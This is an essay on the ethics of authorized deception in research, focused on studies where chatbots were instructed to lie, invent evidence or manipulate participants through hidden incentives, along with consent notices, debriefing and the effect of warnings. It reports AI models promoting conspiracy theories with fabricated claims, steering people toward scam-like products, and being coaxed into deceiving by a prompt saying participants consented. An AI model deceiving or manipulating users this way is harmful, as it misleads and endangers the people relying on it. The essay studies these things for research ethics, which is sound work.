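In the 2007 antidepressant paper, Dowrick and colleagues interviewed 14 general practitioners (GPs), eight psychiatrists and five patients with experience of depression, all in Liverpool. They described a balanced placebo trial in which half the patients would receive the opposite of what they had been told, and asked for views on three versions of it. In one, patients learned of the deception only afterwards. In another, they read the model notice first. In the "minimised" version, patients were told that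 they would "probably" get the drug or "probably" get a placebo, which was true for two thirds of them.

The overwhelming majority rejected disclosure after the fact. Authorized deception was the most commonly accepted version, and GPs and psychiatrists were most willing to recruit for it. The patients preferred the "probably" version, and all five said they would likely join that trial. Only one of the 27 people, a psychiatrist, considered deception in research wrong in itself.

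Many of their conditions were practical. One GP said "I can go with this for a couple of weeks", but would not accept two months. A psychiatrist thought weekly depression scores might make even unannounced deception acceptable, because staff could check that patients were safe. Others doubted whether a severely depressed person could understand and weigh such a complicated form of consent.

People disagreed more about trust. One GP asked how a doctor who had lied to a patient about a trial could expect that patient to believe what the doctor said about their mother or children. Doctors tended to prefer not to know which patients were being misled, so that they could feel honest, while patients tended to want their doctor to know because they thought this would protect them.

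One patient called outright lies in a trial "probably unacceptable" and said no greater good could justify the loss of trust. The same patient was willing to join all three versions, including the one with unannounced lies, if still depressed at the time. People may agree to a deception they think is wrong because they hope to benefit from the study. Payment could have a similar effect in an online experiment, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that participants find the deception acceptable.

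The study was small, the trial was hypothetical, and the patients' own GPs had recruited them. It is better evidence of what considerations people raise than of how common each view is. Dowrick and colleagues concluded that none of the designs was likely to be feasible for antidepressants, partly because the safeguards that made the designs ethical would probably also make them less informative.

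### Objections to the waiver

Even when participants agree in advance, the notice may be too vague to give them a real choice. Wendler and Miller reply that participants never know everything about any study. Um agrees, but sees no reason to stop at a general statement when a more specific one is possible. However, a more specific warning makes the deception easier to detect. One GP in Liverpool had no ethical objection to authorized deception but thought that "you might as well just do a placebo controlled trial", and in the older experiments more concrete foreknowledge tended to change behaviour more. The objection about vagueness is a good one against a form that says only that deception may occur, but it is much weaker if the form gives the subject, the stakes and the time limit.

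Some studies can't include even that much. Um mentions mystery shopping, researchers who pose as participants, and covert research, where people do not know they are in a study. The researchers who posted AI-written comments on Reddit could not have claimed any waiver, because the people they posted to had not agreed to take part.

Another problem is that people object to different things. Um imagines a participant who hates pink and would have refused to enter a laboratory with pink walls. A researcher who didn't mention the colour because it seemed irrelevant has not been dishonest. But a researcher who deliberately deceives people on the grounds that no reasonable person would mind cannot justify the deception to a participant who does. Consent is supposed to show what this particular person is willing to accept, and she may refuse for a bad reason or none. Um adds that a lie can violate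 the right even if it would not have changed her decision, just as a lie about her bank balance can wrong a person who has no plans for the money.

Researchers can partly answer this objection by letting participants rule out topics in advance, such as health or family. But no form short enough to read would cover every lie a participant might object to. For example, someone whose parents lost their savings through a fake guarantee might accept lies about interest rates but not about guarantees.

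Ordinary judgments about consent don't settle the matter either, because they may be wrong. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes experiments by Sommers in which people saw more consent after a lie about the terms of an agreement than after a lie about its basic nature, even though they thought the lie about terms would matter more to the victim. By that standard, a woman who knows she is in a deceptive experiment may have consented even if she cared most about the guarantee.

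Um also argues that nothing done afterwards can undo the wrong of deceiving someone. Payment can make up for a harm, but not for treating a person's rights as for sale. An apology is insincere if the researcher planned the deception and would do it again. Thanking a participant who never had the chance to refuse is like a thief thanking the victim. Debriefing corrects the false belief, and withdrawing the data may return some control, but neither restores the participant's option of not taking part. Miller and colleagues likewise compare debriefing to restitution for a crime, which does not cancel the violation.

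This is a strong argument against unannounced deception. But if the participant has validly waived her right not to be deceived, there is no wrong to undo, and debriefing her fulfills a promise and ends her false belief. If the lie falls outside what she agreed to, the argument applies in full.

Experiments can test whether a debriefing ends the false belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, their updated account of these experiments, reports that in the first one, a chatbot instructed to argue for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points. Participants then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and had a second AI conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

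That is encouraging, but the first conversation had also increased belief in other conspiracy theories it had not discussed, and the correction dealt only with the specific false claims. A debriefing may therefore leave effects that nobody thought to correct.

Lastly, a notice may put people off taking part, and Miller and colleagues count this as a reason against hiding the deception. But a refusal is ambiguous when the notice is vague. Someone who reads that the researchers have "misdescribed certain aspects" of a study may imagine something much worse than a false savings guarantee, and might have agreed to the real deception. A more specific notice makes refusals easier to interpret. Even if a refusal rests on a misunderstanding, it doesn't permit researchers to recruit the same person without the notice.

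### When the model makes up its own lies

In a placebo study, the researchers write the lie and the ethics board can read it beforehand. A chatbot generates its lies in response to what the participant types, so the board can approve the instruction given to the chatbot but can't read the lies in advance.

For the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues removed nearly all the safeguards from the model GPT-4o. This version made about 13 checkable claims per conversation. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, an automated fact-checker rated 26.5% of these claims as false, or three or four per conversation. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o gave one participant invented evidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

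The chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories also made false claims. For the first model, 11.8% of the claims it made when arguing against a theory were false. In a later experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate information, but 4.0% of its claims were still false when it argued against a theory, and 5.9% when it argued for one. Participants who have read that only some partners will give false information have been misinformed if the supposedly honest ones do so too, even though a falsehood told by mistake isn't deception. Promising participants that they will be deceived is also risky, because a model may refuse. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

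Human accomplices in psychology experiments also improvise, but there are usually only a few of them, and researchers can train them and ask them afterwards what they said. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, with different lies in each.

Existing procedures assume that someone knows beforehand what the deception will be. Oregon State University has researchers describe to the board how the deception will take place. Under the eCFR rules, researchers must keep to the approved terms until the board has reviewed any change, and someone must promptly report unanticipated problems that involve risks to participants. If the board has approved lies about savings products, a chatbot that invents a guarantee is within those terms. But if the woman mentions her blood pressure and the chatbot invents a reason for her to stop taking her tablets, the study has gone outside them, although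 no researcher chose to do so.

One solution is to write the lies in advance. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people react when a chatbot refuses to answer, used prepared false answers and displayed them with a typing animation so that they looked live. Participants knew that the answers were AI-generated, but did not learn until the debriefing that some were deliberately false. This method lets a board read every lie. But a prepared text can't respond when the woman asks which government body backs the guarantee, and the ability to answer such questions may be a large part of what makes a chatbot dangerous.

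If the chatbot is to improvise, researchers have to limit it tightly enough for each sentence of the notice to remain true. Take the promise that it may lie about savings products "but about nothing else". An instruction isn't enough to guarantee this, so the researchers would have to test the chatbot or block messages that stray from the subject. Testing has limits of its own. Suppose that they run *n* trial conversations and find no lie on a forbidden subject. The highest rate of such lies that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

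$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no problems appear in 300 test conversations, the true rate of problems could still be about 1%, or ten people in a study of 1,000. That estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones. Shen and colleagues had people check a sample of their conversations to confirm that the chatbot pursued its hidden aim, but not to confirm that it did nothing worse. They also limited the conversations by having participants choose a question from a prepared set and keeping each conversation to five to ten exchanges.

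Keeping the promise to reveal "everything it said that was false" requires a complete record and a person or system that can recognise the falsehoods. Any lie the fact-checker misses will stay uncorrected, and all of the lies may stay uncorrected if the participant closes her browser before the debriefing. It would therefore be prudent to allow only topics on which an uncorrected lie would do little damage. For example, a false guarantee from a fictitious bank would probably do less damage than one from a bank where she could open an account that evening.

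The board's assurance about major risks has to cover the worst lie the chatbot could plausibly tell. If the researchers can't limit how bad that lie could be, the board has no basis for saying the form describes the major risks accurately, and the participant waives her right without knowing how much she is giving up.

### What the rules require

American federal rules mention authorized deception explicitly, but only as a condition of an exemption from most of the usual regulation. The exemption, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), covers studies of "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. They must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The exemption also has privacy conditions. If the researchers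 deceive people about "the nature or purposes of the research", it applies only if each participant has agreed in advance, knowing that they will be unaware of or misled about these things.

The wording fits a false cover story better than a lying chatbot. A chatbot that invents a savings guarantee is lying about a bond, and whether it is also lying about the nature of the research is open to argument. A federal advisory committee used the broader phrase "the planned deception" in guidance published by HHS (2017), which would more naturally include the chatbot's lie.

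The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. In one of its examples, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey, knowing that they will learn some aspects of the research only afterwards, and the researchers secretly vary whether the bill suggests a tip. This study qualifies for the exemption. In another example, students use a simulated dating app, and each is rejected by a match who is really a member of the research team. This study does not qualify, even though the students know that the researchers are withholding some of the goals and methods, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated. Agreeing to deception does not make an intervention benign. A study that used a short chatbot conversation about a fictitious bond might well be exempt, but one that used a chatbot to exploit someone's loneliness probably would not.

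Researchers who don't want to warn participants can still ask an ethics board to approve an altered consent procedure, if the study poses minimal risk and meets the other conditions. The federal rules also apply only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so an AI company that pays for its own experiment may fall outside them.

Section 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's code, which sets conditions for deceptive research, does not require prior authorization, an omission that Wendler and Miller criticised. University policies vary. Oregon State University encourages researchers to seek prior agreement "when appropriate". University of Nevada, Reno's *Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception* (2024) has researchers tell participants "when feasible" that some information is missing, but lets them omit this, with a justification,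 if it might affect the results. It also lets researchers choose whether to allow participants to withdraw their data, whereas the APA code requires them to allow it.

The sample notices from both universities say only that the form leaves out some information or that the researchers will explain the full purpose later. None says that anyone will state something false. The federal committee also accepted this kind of notice when it counted the restaurant customers as having agreed to deception, although they had heard only that they would learn some aspects of the study later. Such a notice may satisfy an ethics board, but a woman who signs it has agreed only to wait for some of the facts, not to let a chatbot lie to her about a guarantee.

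## What recent AI experiments told their participants

Researchers who test deceptive or manipulative chatbots have differed widely in how much they tell participants in advance. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, described the study neutrally and revealed the deception afterwards. Shen and colleagues told participants that they were leaving out some details, and Costello and colleagues told them that information might not be accurate. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave the plainest notice, stating on the consent form that the study required some deception. Researchers who recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, may deceive only participants who have told the site they are willing to be deceived (Prolific,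 *Can I run studies that deceive participants?*).

| What participants knew beforehand | Example | What the researchers hid | Debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general topic of the study | Sabour and colleagues | Some assistants had instructions to steer people towards harmful choices | The study's real aims and the best choice in each situation |
| That they had once agreed to deceptive studies in general | Prolific's screening question | Whether this particular study was deceptive | Compulsory, including for people who drop out |
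| That some details were missing and the content might be mildly persuasive | Shen and colleagues | The chatbot's hidden incentive | The incentive and the purpose of the research |
| That information might not be accurate | Costello and colleagues | In three of four experiments, the chatbot had permission to invent evidence | A written disclosure, then a corrective conversation with an AI |
| That the study required some deception | Jones and colleagues | The advisor was an AI with instructions to argue for set answers, some of them false | The advisor's instructions and a list of correct answers |

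### A neutral description, with the truth afterwards

Sabour and colleagues told participants that they were studying personalized AI-assisted decision-making. This description was accurate but incomplete, because it didn't mention that some of the assistants would push participants toward bad choices.

Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations. Half had to choose a product, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and the rest had to decide how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. One of the harmful products resembled an online scam. It was unusually cheap, had few or no reviews, and was available only by pre-order. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

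A third of the participants used an assistant instructed to help them. Another third used an assistant that was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. The rest used an assistant with the same scoring system and a list of manipulative tactics, such as creating false urgency.

With the helpful assistant, people shifted to a harmful option in 28.3% of the financial cases. With the hidden aim, they did so in 61.4%. In the emotional cases, the figures were 12.8% and 42.3%. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. (The financial figures come from the paper's main text and detailed results; its abstract has 35.8% and 62.3%.)

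These percentages are shares of situations, three per person, and they count a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift. They therefore don't mean that six people in ten gave up a good product for a harmful one. Perhaps more telling, people moved to the best product in 31.7% of cases after talking to the helpful assistant, but in only 5.3% after talking to the one with the hidden aim.

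Most participants do not seem to have suspected anything. Sabour and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in people's comments but did not ask directly about ulterior motives. In the financial group, the share who mentioned being influenced was 13.2% among those whose assistant had only the hidden aim and 28.9% among those whose assistant also had the tactics. Others may have had doubts and kept quiet. Straight after the study, the researchers explained its real aims, the best choice in each situation and why the other options might be harmful. They did not collect ratings again, so it is unknown whether the explanation undid the shift.

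A neutral description can also help researchers carry out more elaborate deceptions. To test whether people would act on their new opinions, Akbulut and colleagues invited participants, after conversations about public policy, to donate some of a guaranteed bonus to a non-profit organisation that the researchers had invented. A quick search might have exposed the deception, but participants were not allowed to leave the browser window. In the health experiment, participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement that did not exist. A participant who had just read that some information would be false might have doubted that the organisation was real and kept the money for that reason.

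Studies that begin with a neutral description have ended very differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on trust in AI advice, participants knew that the scenario was fictional, but not that the assistant had been instructed to argue that experts were exaggerating a risk, without openly disagreeing with those experts. The researchers did not debrief participants. They judged the risk low because the city, its flood barrier and its budget were invented, so the assistant was not arguing about any real belief or decision. This argument is reasonable for the flood barrier, but a general impression that experts exaggerate could persist after the study, much as the chatbots that promoted one conspiracy theory also increased belief in others.

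*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), by contrast, told participants about the deception only afterwards. Participants were told that the study was testing how useful a cybersecurity chatbot was, and after three tasks the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave wrong advice. At the end they revealed the switch, gave a presentation on the correct advice and asked participants to sign "the real consent form". Anyone who refused was still paid in full, and the researchers would delete their data. This gave participants control over their data, but if Um is right that nothing done afterwards can undo the wrong, the form came too late to authorize the deception.

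Learning about a chatbot's hidden aims can be uncomfortable, even when those aims were mild. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, an AI companion that had a hidden goal for each conversation. In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually revealed the goals and the profiles Day had built of its users. Some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted after seeing how Day worked.

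### Agreement given to a recruitment platform

Prolific asks people for this consent earlier, before researchers invite them to a study. Researchers who plan to deceive participants must apply a screening question, and can invite only people who have answered "Yes, I would be comfortable to take part in such a study." Participants cannot see which screening questions a study uses, and Prolific's *What are deception studies?* tells them that they "won't be able to tell which studies involve deception beforehand".

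This is close to the pool of willing people that Milgram suggested in 1977. It appeals to researchers because the invitation to a deceptive study looks like any other. The woman with £5,000 might have answered the question about deception months ago, and would now see only an offer to try out a savings chatbot, with nothing in the study itself to make her suspicious.

It is harder to say what she agreed to. The company's examples of deception are an AI that poses as another participant, a false account of a study's topic, and a bonus that may not be real. They do not include a chatbot that gives false financial advice, and she may have expected something milder when she agreed. Um's complaint about "global" consent applies more strongly here than to the 2005 notice, because readers of that notice at least know which study it concerns.

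If all researchers follow the rule, participants who answer no to the screening question can believe what they are told in every study, while those who answer yes have some reason to doubt even the honest ones. The screening may also bias the results, since people willing to be deceived may differ from those who are not.

Prolific's other rules include some of the limits missing from the question. Researchers may not collect personal information by deception or even pretend to collect it, whatever disclaimers they add. A study might therefore be allowed to give a false savings guarantee, but not to show a fake bank's form for opening an account. Researchers must also debrief participants who leave early or run out of time. Prolific suggests debriefing them on screen immediately after the deceptive part, or in a follow-up message. This partly solves the problem of a participant who closes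 her browser while she still believes the guarantee.

The rules also require researchers to clear up any deception about bonuses and forbid them from rejecting a participant's work because the deception influenced the answers. After the debriefing, participants should have a chance to withdraw their consent.

### A notice that some details are missing

Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 participants through Prolific and also gave them some warning in the study itself. In their ethics statement, they write that they treated the work as involving authorized deception because the chatbots had incentives that participants would not learn about until the end.

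An appendix to the paper contains the consent text. Participants read that they would have a short conversation with an AI assistant about a fictional everyday scenario, and that some content might involve "mild persuasive language" or emotionally charged topics. The researchers said they would leave out some details at first to keep the results valid. They promised a full debriefing and told participants they could stop at any time.

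The text does not mention deception, false information or hidden incentives. Participants had therefore agreed to some persuasion and to learning some of the facts later. The 2005 notice would also have disclosed that the researchers had deliberately misdescribed something. An ethics board approved the study, and the federal advisory committee accepted similarly general wording in its restaurant example. Researchers evidently use the term "authorized deception" for notices that disclose quite different amounts, so readers can't tell from the label alone what participants knew.

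Participants chose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, in this case that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. In four of the six experimental groups, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, which it was instructed never to reveal. The incentive was harmful in two of these groups, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, and beneficial in the other two. At each turn, the chatbot received three random tactics, such as inducing guilt or inventing scarcity, and could use one or none. In the remaining two groups, it was instructed to be neutral.

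After the conversation, participants' ratings had moved by an average of 15.7 points. This average counts the size of each change regardless of direction, so it isn't directly comparable with the smaller effects reported in other studies. If one person moved up 15 points and another moved down 15, the average would be 15, even though the changes cancel out. The figure also includes people who spoke to a neutral chatbot and people who moved the slider carelessly.

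If the direction of each change is kept, the average was 0.148 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 22.4 points, this is only

$$0.148 \times 22.4 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

That figure is no better as a measure of manipulation, because the harmful and beneficial incentives pushed people in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. The most useful result comes from comparing groups, which showed that a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would shift towards the harmful belief. So a notice about persuasive language and missing details did not stop the hidden incentives from influencing participants.

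In the debriefing, Shen and colleagues revealed the chatbot's incentive and explained that they were studying covert influence. They also asked participants how morally wrong they considered the incentive. But like Sabour and colleagues, they did not ask them to rate the original statement again, so their results cannot show whether the debriefing restored anyone's earlier opinion.

### A notice that information might not be accurate

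Costello and colleagues told participants on the consent form that information presented during the study might not be accurate. Shen and colleagues' participants got no such warning. Miller and colleagues called very similar wording in the dexamfetamine study an understatement at best. In three of the four conspiracy experiments, the researchers had allowed the chatbots to invent evidence, which participants could not have guessed from the consent form's warning.

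The 3,996 participants were American adults. To take part, they had to name a conspiracy theory and rate its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They knew they were talking to an AI, and a computer randomly assigned them to one that argued for or against the theory. Every group had a persuasive conversation, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in groups without one.

In the first experiment, where the model had lost nearly all its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and lowered belief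 by 14.0 points.

The notice does not seem to have made people especially wary. In the first experiment, participants rated the chatbot that promoted a theory and the one that argued against it as about equally unbiased, and they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger. Trust in AI also rose more among people who talked to the promoting chatbot than among those in the other group.

Part of the explanation may be that a chatbot can mislead people with facts. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the fourth experiment, 40.7% of Claude's claims in favour of a theory were false, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's, but Claude was at least as persuasive. A person who has read that information might be inaccurate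 may check for false statements and still accept a misleading selection of true ones. Checking for false statements would also fail to reveal the savings chatbot's hidden commission.

### Whether correction reversed the false beliefs

The case for exposing people to such claims depends partly on being able to correct the claims afterwards, and Costello and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than the other researchers. Participants whose chatbot had promoted a theory first read that the chatbot might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the first conversation's transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and was assigned to identify and rebut each false claim. Finally, they rated the theory for a third time.

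On average, the correction in the second experiment reversed the effect. Participants' belief fell by 15.4 points after the correction, to 3.2 points below its starting level. In the first experiment, belief had ended 5.8 points below its starting level. The corrections also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, with the newer models.

Participants may have answered only to please the researchers, since they had just confirmed that the chatbot had probably misled them and knew which answer was wanted. The fourth experiment provides some evidence against this. People whose chatbot had argued against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and they kept their new scepticism afterwards. If people were simply rejecting whatever the first chatbot had argued, their belief in the theory should have gone back up.

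A bigger gap is that participants gave the third rating immediately after the correction. The correction was a conversation with an AI, and the follow-up to the June 2026 study found that such conversations can lose most of their effect within months. If people forgot the rebuttal sooner than the story it rebutted, some of the false belief could return. A group's average belief can also end below its starting point while some members remain more convinced than before.

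It is also unclear how complete the correction was. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot argued against the theory from the outset finished 12.1 points below their starting level, about six points lower than those who heard the false case and then the correction. The comparison isn't exact, since arguing against a whole theory differs from rebutting a list of claims. But it suggests that some of the first chatbot's influence may have remained, masked by the effect of the second.

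A specific rebuttal before the woman leaves is still probably the best protection available against a false claim about a savings guarantee. It is less clear what the second chatbot would rebut if the first had made her feel guilty or encouraged her to rely on it instead of her friends.

### A notice that the study involves deception

Jones and colleagues came closest to the procedure Miller and colleagues proposed. On the consent form, they told psychology students that some deception was necessary and that a full debriefing would follow. In the instructions, they added that the student's advisor "may not always be correct" and encouraged critical thinking.

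The students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. The instructions didn't identify the advisor as an AI or mention that it would argue for a set answer. Jones and colleagues gave the model permission to produce false information. They also used the consent notice to help persuade the model to cooperate, telling it in the prompt that the participant had consented to temporary deception.

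The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the advisor because, on the last question, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average). Some students never learned whether their advisor's earlier answers had been correct. Among these, 48% adopted the false answer if the advisor had been wrong on all four previous questions, and 38% did so if it had been right on all four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI displayed the false answer without discussion, the corresponding figures were only 16% and 19%.

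Feedback helped more than general advice to be critical. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 21% accepted the advisor's final false answer if it had been consistently wrong before, compared with 67% if it had always been right. Someone making a real savings decision might not get such feedback until the bond fails.

Students had read that the study involved deception, but the deception could have been in any part of it, so the notice did not make it obvious who the deceiver was. In the first experiment, where students also got feedback, those with a consistently wrong advisor noticed that it was often wrong. When asked why, they rated honest error (5.7 out of 7 on average) about as likely as instructions to mislead them (5.9).

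In the debriefing, Jones and colleagues revealed that the advisor had been an AI instructed to argue for particular answers. They also listed every question with its correct answer, so participants could check what they had been told. Such a list is much easier to make for physics puzzles than for conspiracy theories, about which a chatbot can make up many false claims.

### Why these results cannot reveal the effect of a notice

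Jones and colleagues used the most explicit notice and still found very large effects. In their second experiment, which gave students no feedback, the advisor persuaded them on the final question about nine times in ten. If the studies were comparable, this would suggest that admitting to deception makes people easier to deceive.

But those students' initial confidence in their answers to that question averaged only 23%, so many were close to guessing. Costello and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved on a scale, and Sabour and colleagues counted changes in people's preferred option. The studies also used different models, topics and kinds of participant. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of a sentence on a consent form.

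None of the researchers randomly varied the notice within a study, so no group faced the same chatbot without the warning, and the notice's influence on the results is unknown. In the first conspiracy experiment, the chatbot moved participants who had received the notice by 13.6 points. It would have moved unwarned people by about 15 points if the notice had reduced the effect by a tenth, or by about 27 if the notice had halved it.

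## How a warning changes what an AI can do

To measure a warning's effect, researchers need to compare people who received it with people who talked to the same chatbot without it. Several teams published such experiments in 2026. Their warnings were about persuasion, bias or advertising and did not mention lies, and participants read them just before the conversation rather than in a consent notice. Even so, these experiments are the best available evidence on how well a short warning can protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

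The number to look for is the warning reduction, written *r*, which is the share of the unwarned effect that disappears when people receive a warning:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{effect with a warning}}{\text{effect without a warning}}$$

If a chatbot raises unwarned people's opinion of a savings bond by 11 points and warned people's opinion by 6.6, the warning has reduced the chatbot's effect by 40%, so *r* is 0.4. An *r* of zero would mean that the warning did nothing, and an *r* of one would mean that it protected people completely.

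### Why a warning might work

Forewarning is psychologists' term for telling people in advance that a message or conversation may try to persuade or mislead them. One theory is that forewarned people use the time before the message to prepare counterarguments. In two experiments that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1977, participants learned that they would receive a message opposing their own views, and listed their thoughts while they waited. Warned people in such experiments tend to think of objections to the message, and of support for their own side, before they hear it. After the message, participants in these two experiments were about 0.75 standard deviations further from its position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

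Another theory, from Friestad and Wright (1994), is that people resist persuasion when they recognise it. A remark that seemed friendly then looks like a sales technique. The woman with £5,000 could react this way without knowing anything about bonds, as long as she knew the chatbot wanted to sell her one. Without a warning, she might not suspect this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so were less resistant to opposing views.

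A third possibility is reactance, Brehm's term from the 1960s for the urge to resist pressure because it threatens one's freedom to hold an opinion. People can feel it without thinking about the topic. If it were the main cause, warnings that mention an intent to persuade should work better than warnings that only describe the message.

### What the older experiments found

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, averaged the results of experiments from the early 1960s to the late 1990s in two meta-analyses. The first covered 17 studies that measured opinions after the message. Warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people by 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48), and 16 of the 17 studies found a difference in that direction. If ratings of the savings bond had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would be nearly ten points.

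The message still had some effect on warned people, who in seven studies ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to its position than people who had received neither warning nor message. If all these studies were comparable, the unwarned effect would be 0.38 + 0.21 = 0.59, and *r* would be 0.38 ÷ 0.59, or about 64%. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from overlapping but different sets of studies.

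The effect of a warning also varied widely around the average, depending on how much the topic mattered to participants. Six experiments tested this, for example by telling students that their university would introduce a new policy either soon or years later. A warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the consequences were close and by 0.01 when they were distant. In three experiments, an unrelated task distracted participants between the warning and the message, and the warning had no detectable effect.

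These results favour the counterargument theory, since people need both a reason and a chance to think. They count against reactance as the main cause, because warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade produced about as much resistance (0.45) as warnings that gave only the topic and position (0.42).

In the second meta-analysis, 20 studies measured opinions after the warning but before the message, and people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. McGuire and Millman had suggested in 1965 that people who expect to lose an argument move in advance to avoid feeling gullible, so they can tell themselves that nobody persuaded them. In line with this, Wood and Quinn found that the shift was large when people expected to hear from an expert and absent when they expected to hear from someone like themselves. It also disappeared when the experimenters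 announced that they had cancelled the message. On topics that mattered to people, though, opinions moved away from the expected message.

If an experimenter gives a warning before asking for the first rating, that rating may therefore measure an opinion that has already shifted. The researchers who studied opinions in 2026 avoided this by asking for the first rating before the warning. Consent notices always come before the first rating, but they probably distort it little, because they rarely give the position that the partner will argue for. Three older studies found no detectable shift when the warning gave only the topic.

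The older findings may not apply to chatbots. Participants in those studies read or heard a single message and got no reply to any objections they thought of. A warned saver who asks a chatbot why she should trust the guarantee will get a reply, possibly a good one, so a warning might work less well in a conversation than it did against a single message.

### A general warning before a political conversation

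In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that chatbots make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that "they may present information in a biased or selective way". It did not say that the chatbot in the experiment would do any of this.

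In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four opinion ratings with a choice of which of two charities should get a $100 donation. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, such as whether to raise the minimum wage or keep the death penalty. Some of them also read a more specific warning, which said that the AI had instructions to persuade them and which side it would argue.

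Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. Orchinik and Rand did not detect any added protection from the specific warning, which told participants which way the chatbot would argue. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific warning by 3.5. These estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true difference between the two warnings of about three points in either direction.

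The percentage can understate how much persuasion a warning prevents, because not all of the measured change is necessarily persuasion. The chatbot argued against each participant's first answer, except that a computer chose the direction at random when the answer was between 40 and 60. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, so some of the movement toward the chatbot's position may be drift. Suppose that ratings moved by eight points without a warning and by four with one, and that two points of each shift were drift. The warning would seem to have removed half the effect, but persuasion would have fallen from six points to two, making *r* 67%. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. The difference between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because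 drift would affect both groups equally.

Orchinik and Rand found that the warning reduced persuasion by 48.1% when they pooled the reductions as percentages. When they pooled them in points, the reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which unwarned people moved on average. The chatbots were much more persuasive on some issues than on others, so the two ways of averaging probably weighted the two experiments differently. The warning clearly worked, but "about half" describes its effect better than 48.1%.

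Warned people scored 0.8 points out of 100 lower on general trust in AI than unwarned people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was targeted and did not just make people cynical about chatbots. However, general trust in AI differs from trust in a particular honest partner, and their experiments did not include an honest partner.

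### What a partner is and what it wants

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this kind of disclosure protects people from persuasion. In the week before the rule took effect, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All the participants learned that the conversation was part of a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

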